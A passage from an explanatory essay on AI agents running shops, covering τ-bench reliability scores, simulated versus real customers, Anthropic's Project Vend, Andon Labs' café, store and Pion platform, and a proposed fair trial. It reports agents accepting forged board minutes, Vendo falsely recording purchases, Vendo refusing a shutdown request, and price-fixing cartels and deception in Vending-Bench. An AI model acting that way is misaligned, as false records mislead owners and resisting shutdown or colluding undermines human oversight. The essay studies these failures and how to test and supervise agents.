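*τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, tests how consistently agents follow rules when handling customer requests for an online shop and an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, with private instructions about what to ask for. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database matches the correct outcome, so an agent fails if it grants a refund that the policy forbids.

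The benchmark runs each task several times and reports pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent has probability p of succeeding on each attempt at a task, this chance is pᵏ, as for a chain of decisions. The score is the average over all tasks.

Two agents with the same average can have very different scores:

| How an average success rate of 90% could arise | Success in all eight attempts |
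|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% |
| 100% on four fifths of tasks, 50% on the rest | 80% |
| 100% on nine tenths of tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% |

The agent in the last row is the most predictable, so an owner could find out which tasks it always fails and give those to a person. The agent in the first row might fail at any task, which makes it much harder to supervise.

When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but on fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been fairly reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. METR's repeated runs show the same pattern for programming.

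When an agent should refuse a request, pass^k is the chance that it refuses all k times the request is made. An agent that refuses 90% of the time would give in at least once to 57% of customers who asked eight times. Real customers may succeed more often, because they can change their approach after each refusal.

A later version, *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds technical support for mobile phones. The customer has to do part of the work, such as changing a setting on the phone, and the agent can only give instructions. This resembles Mona's dependence on its baristas. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could make all the changes themselves.

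Models have improved a lot since then. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on the phone tasks and 91.9% on the shop tasks of τ²-bench. The phone score leaves almost no room for newer models to show progress. The shop score is an average over single attempts, so the share of tasks the model would complete in all eight attempts could be anywhere from about 51% to 92%, depending on whether it fails the same tasks each time.

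### Real people in place of simulated customers

Agents may score well on these benchmarks partly because the simulated customers are easier to serve than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who played the customers in all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to each other, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers, which also rated the service more favourably than people did. More capable models weren't necessarily better at imitating people.

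*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who played the customer in the shop tasks. The simulations overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. That figure shows how much simulators differ from one another, not from real people, but it is larger than many of the differences between leading models.

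The same study found that agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. A single average can hide this difference, and an agent could do worse than its benchmark score suggests in a shop whose customers differ from the simulated ones.

Even these studies leave out much of what happened in the newsroom. The participants had assigned goals, such as exchanging an order, and gained nothing by tricking the agent into breaking its rules. A closer test would let people keep any discount they got, share their methods, and deal with the same agent for several weeks.

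## What has narrowed the gap

Agents have become better at running office vending machines. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results for 2025, which shows heavy losses in April and May and steady profits from October. In between, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents.

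### Tools and procedures

Some of the new tools made up for poor memory. Customer-management software gave Claudius a searchable record of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, so it could check what it had already promised someone. It could also set reminders for itself.

The inventory system now also always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item, the most direct remedy for selling tungsten cubes below cost. Claudius could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites, and could create payment links to collect the money for a special order before buying the goods. A payment link protects the shop even if the agent misjudges a customer, while a cost figure helps only if the agent takes it into account.

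Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, Anthropic instructed it to research both before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic.

The procedure also meant that Claudius didn't have to remember to check prices, because every new product request was a cue to do so. Luna had no similar cue to open the file containing its attendance policy.

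### A merchandise agent and a chief executive

Anthropic added a second agent, Clothius, to design and order T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. The Decoder reports that its most popular product, a stress ball, had a profit margin of over 40%, while the branded hats sold at a loss of about 50%. Anthropic thinks Clothius helped partly because Claudius could then concentrate on food and drinks. But the goods themselves may explain some of the profit, because customers can't compare prices for an Anthropic stress ball as they can for a can of cola.

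Seymour Cash, the supervising agent, was less useful. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. After Seymour Cash was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. However, it approved about eight times as many of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently as it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

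More refunds can cancel the savings from fewer discounts. Suppose Claudius had been giving 100 discounts of 25% a month on $10 items, along with 10 full refunds. Cutting the discounts to 20 would save $200, but raising the refunds to 30 would cost $200. Anthropic reports the changes only as ratios, so the net effect is unknown, but the company suspects the business became profitable in spite of Seymour Cash.

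Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Two agents that each miss 10% of bad deals would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same deals. The onion contract got past both agents. They also sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" when left alone at night, until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

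### Why nobody can say which change worked

Four of the changes to the shop were newer models, better tools, required procedures and a supervisor. There are sixteen possible combinations of these, including having none of them. Anthropic started with none and ended with all four. It tried some other combinations along the way, but at different times, in different offices and with customers who were getting tired of haggling.

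The improvement has many possible explanations. The newer model might have made a profit with the old tools, or the old model might have done so with the cost display. Or both changes might have been necessary, because an agent has to see the cost and also resist a customer who argues for a lower price.

The timing doesn't show whether the newer model or the earlier fixes led to the steady profits that began in October. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the new model could explain the change. But Seymour Cash's message about a third-quarter target suggests that it was already in charge before October, and the earlier fixes could have taken effect slowly. The Decoder credits structure more than "raw intelligence". Anthropic makes the narrower claim that procedures were one of the most effective changes, without ranking them above the new models.

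Vending-Bench 2 comes closer to isolating the effect of better models, since Andon Labs runs different models through the same simulated business. The best score nearly tripled in ten months, so better models probably account for some of the progress in real shops too.

### A new model in the café

Andon Labs kept the same café premises when it moved Mona from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5, so the café is a better comparison than the two phases of Project Vend. Mona bought too much when it ran on Gemini. Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) lists 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. The napkins would last 600 days at ten sales a day and one napkin per sale.

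The newer model was stricter about supplies but bought too little. To avoid waste, Mona eventually stopped ordering fresh food, although some waste is a normal cost of selling it.

Suppose a bun costs the café $1.50 and sells for $4. An extra bun earns $2.50 if somebody buys it and loses $1.50 if nobody does, so it is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 1.50 ÷ 4, or 37.5%. A café that follows this rule will have buns left over on about five days out of eight, and the only way to guarantee no waste is to order none.

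Ordering no buns also removes the feedback that could reveal the mistake, because the sales figures are the same whether nobody wants one or twenty people do. Mona could have ordered a dozen one Friday as a trial, or asked the baristas to note every customer who left without eating.

Kenh14 reports that Andon Labs moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model to help the café through the winter. If this was a further upgrade after the summer, the new model kept a policy that was driving customers away.

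GPT-5.5 took over with little cash left, which may be one reason its orders were small, and the early curiosity about the café had probably faded. The continuing losses that Tuutti reported in November therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 was a worse manager than Gemini.

### Forged letters and lost orders

A 2026 test by journalists gives some evidence that agents have become harder to fool. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One editor had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected the letter. About six months earlier, the agents in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom had accepted forged board minutes and given everything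 away.

The Fortune test was easier because the journalists asked for things like firearms and marijuana, which developers train their models to refuse whoever is asking. A request for a free PlayStation is harmless, though granting it is bad for business.

Vendo did worse at ordinary trade. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things in parallel.

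A false note can do more harm than a missing one. An agent that finds no record of a purchase may check its email, but one that finds a note marked "bought" has no reason to. To prevent this, the harness could mark an item as bought only after the seller confirms the order.

The Next Web concludes from the shops that agents are getting better at commerce but not at discernment. Fortune's test suggests the opposite, because Vendo spotted the forgery but lost the orders. Agents may do better when one message contains everything they need, as the forged letter did.

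### The people behind the agents

Petersson told Fortune that agents were running real businesses without any human decision-makers. Y Combinator, an investor in Andon Labs, uses a similar description on its page about the company: "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

Some of the human help is compatible with these claims, since a human manager also relies on other people to carry boxes. Andon Labs also charged its vending agents fees, which makes restocking look more like an ordinary business expense.

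But people also corrected the agents' judgement. In Project Vend, people stopped the onion contract, put Seymour Cash back in charge and checked every purchase. At Andon Market, staff prompted Luna's dismissal decision and then reviewed it. Petersson said the company would also step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

The Next Web's claim that every important decision at the store has followed a human prompt is a fair description of the dismissal, but it seems too strong overall, since Luna chose the stock and hired its first employees with only general instructions.

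A few interventions prevent most of the damage, so the number of interventions understates their importance. The vending agent in the $1 promotion promised goods worth about $493,000 on paper, about 35 times what all seven machines had sold by then. It cancelled the orders only after asking Andon Labs for guidance.

Relying on one agent can also leave a shop's staff unable to help customers. In June, two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The employee couldn't accept any payment, even cash, because nobody had authorised it. The doctors then emailed Luna for about two weeks. Its payment links failed, and the mugs arrived broken. Most shops avoid this problem by letting the clerk take payment when the manager is out.

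Owners also need a way to take over. When a Fortune employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused. That may have been right, since the employee had no authority over it, but an owner should be able to shut an agent down without its agreement.

Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning at the café. Mona can't be fined or taken to court, so in practice the company would be responsible. That gives the company a good reason to keep checking Mona's decisions, however capable the model becomes.

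### Pion

On 14 September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, the platform on which it runs its own shops, and opened a waiting list for outsiders. According to iXBT's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian report on the launch, the user sets a general direction and an agent called Andonos divides the work among other agents. These agents have email, a phone line, a browser, a secure terminal and access to bank accounts. Andon Labs had been refining the system internally for over a year and offers grants to some outside teams to test it.

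Andonos does a job much like Seymour Cash's, so it may have the same weakness. If it runs on the same model as the agents below it, it will probably miss many of the mistakes they miss.

iXBT reports that the businesses running on Pion still lose money. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, which includes a French translation of the company's announcement, is more specific. The best models could run vending machines at a profit by late 2025, while rent and wages kept the store and the café in the red. According to the announcement, simulations don't give a complete picture of how models behave in the real world, and opening Pion to others is a way to find out what agents can do in more kinds of business.

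No outside user appears to have published results from Pion. Around the launch, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report by the local news site SFGate, whose headline described Andon Market as having no customers and losing money fast. One visit can't show how busy a shop usually is, but average sales of about $130 a day suggest quiet hours were common.

Results from early users will be hard to interpret. People will choose businesses they expect to suit an agent, and those who make money are more likely to write about it. An owner who fixes the agent's mistakes may report the profit without mentioning the fixes. No one will learn much from Pion unless Andon Labs publishes results for every business on it, including those that closed, and the hours people spent helping.

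### Will better models and tools be enough?

Andon Labs expects the store and the café to become profitable eventually, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the announcement. The company reports that both have improved noticeably with each new model, but calls this a qualitative impression. Petersson told Fortune that agents can already run a vending business, and could run something like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. He doubts that people could do much better than agents at vending. In the simulator, Claude Opus 4 beat Andon Labs' human baseline in May 2025, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, but nobody appears to have published a comparison on real vending machines.

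Andon Labs thinks smarter models will stop making mistakes like the email to the FBI, but that schemes such as price-fixing may get worse as models become more capable. Training can help with such schemes. Anthropic changed its training after the cartels in Vending-Bench, and Opus 4.8 deceived others much less.

Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur quoted in InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця* (2026), argues that Mona failed because Andon Labs told it to run a café without giving it proper limits, not because it is stupid. A cap on order sizes would have prevented the 6,000 napkins, and a rule to keep some fresh food on the menu would have prevented the empty display case.

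Somebody still has to think of these rules. In Project Vend, people noticed that Claudius quoted prices carelessly, worked out a remedy and wrote it into the instructions. The shop improved, but Anthropic's staff did much of the learning. An owner who has to find each fault and write a rule against it is still doing an important part of the manager's job. This is the best evidence from the shops that present agents lack the ability to learn continually, or the judgement to see that their own rules need changing.

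However, managers in a large chain don't write most of their own procedures either. Head office learns from mistakes in one shop and sends new rules to all the others. If the same checklist works for a thousand vending machines, it hardly matters that a person wrote it, but it matters more in a café whose customers, suppliers and street are unlike any other café's.

One way to decide between these views would be to have a capable agent run a kind of shop new to its designers and leave its harness unchanged for a year. If the agent found and fixed its own recurring mistakes, better models and general-purpose tools would probably be enough, but if the mistakes continued until a person wrote a rule against them, something else would still be needed. The café is the closest thing to such a trial so far. Mona went from summer to November without bringing back the food, which supports the pessimistic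 view, but only weakly, because this was a single café that had nearly run out of money.

### A fair test

A better experiment would randomly assign managers to many similar shops with the same starting cash, costs and range of suppliers. Vending machines would be the best place to start because they are cheap. An older model and a newer one would each run some machines with basic tools and some with the improved ones. This would separate the effect of the model from that of the tools.

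People would manage some of the other machines. One group would work remotely, with the same messages, records and camera pictures as the agents, while another could visit in person. The difference in performance between the two groups would measure how much a manager loses by not being there. If the remote managers did much better than the agents, physical absence couldn't fully explain the agents' mistakes.

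The number of machines in a study strongly affects whether it can detect a difference between two kinds of manager. Suppose similar machines usually differ by about $1,000 in yearly profit for reasons unrelated to the manager. Researchers would then need about 17 machines for each kind of manager to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of $1,000 at the usual 5% threshold, or about six for each to detect a difference of $2,000.

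Having managers take turns at the same machine would require fewer machines, but the effects of one manager's bad decisions would carry over to the next. A customer who has decided never to return because of one manager will still be gone when the next takes over. Because decisions can have such lasting effects, each manager should also have at least a year.

Customers should know that the manager may be an AI, but not which machines an AI manages, because they may otherwise treat the agents differently. An Anthropic experiment in April 2026 suggests that people don't easily notice differences between agents. Claude negotiated 186 deals, worth about $4,000 in total, for 69 employees in a classified-ads market. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and found clear differences in performance that the participants couldn't detect.

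Researchers would also have to log every human intervention, including how long it took, whether the agent had asked for help and what it was about to do. Suppose a machine's reported profit is $3,000, but staff spent 20 hours helping the agent, at $50 an hour, and blocked two deals that would have lost a total of $1,500. After deducting the staff time and the prevented losses, the profit would have been $500. Researchers could also save a copy of the agent before each correction and check whether it would have caught the mistake itself, much as Andon Labs replayed Luna's dismissal decision. They would need to keep the same log for the human managers, because people ask for help too.

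Petersson suggests a cheaper approach, in which a company lets an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one to see where it fails. This would reveal many of the simpler mistakes, such as ordering eggs for a kitchen without a stove. But it couldn't measure profit, because the agent's decisions wouldn't affect anyone. If the real shop charges $2 for a cola and the shadow agent would have charged $3, nobody learns how many customers would have paid $3.

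Andon Labs has the machines and experience to run a full trial. But its main customers are AI labs, according to AI Engineer, and Pion now gives it a direct interest in agents running businesses well. Someone else should therefore keep the accounts and the log of interventions.
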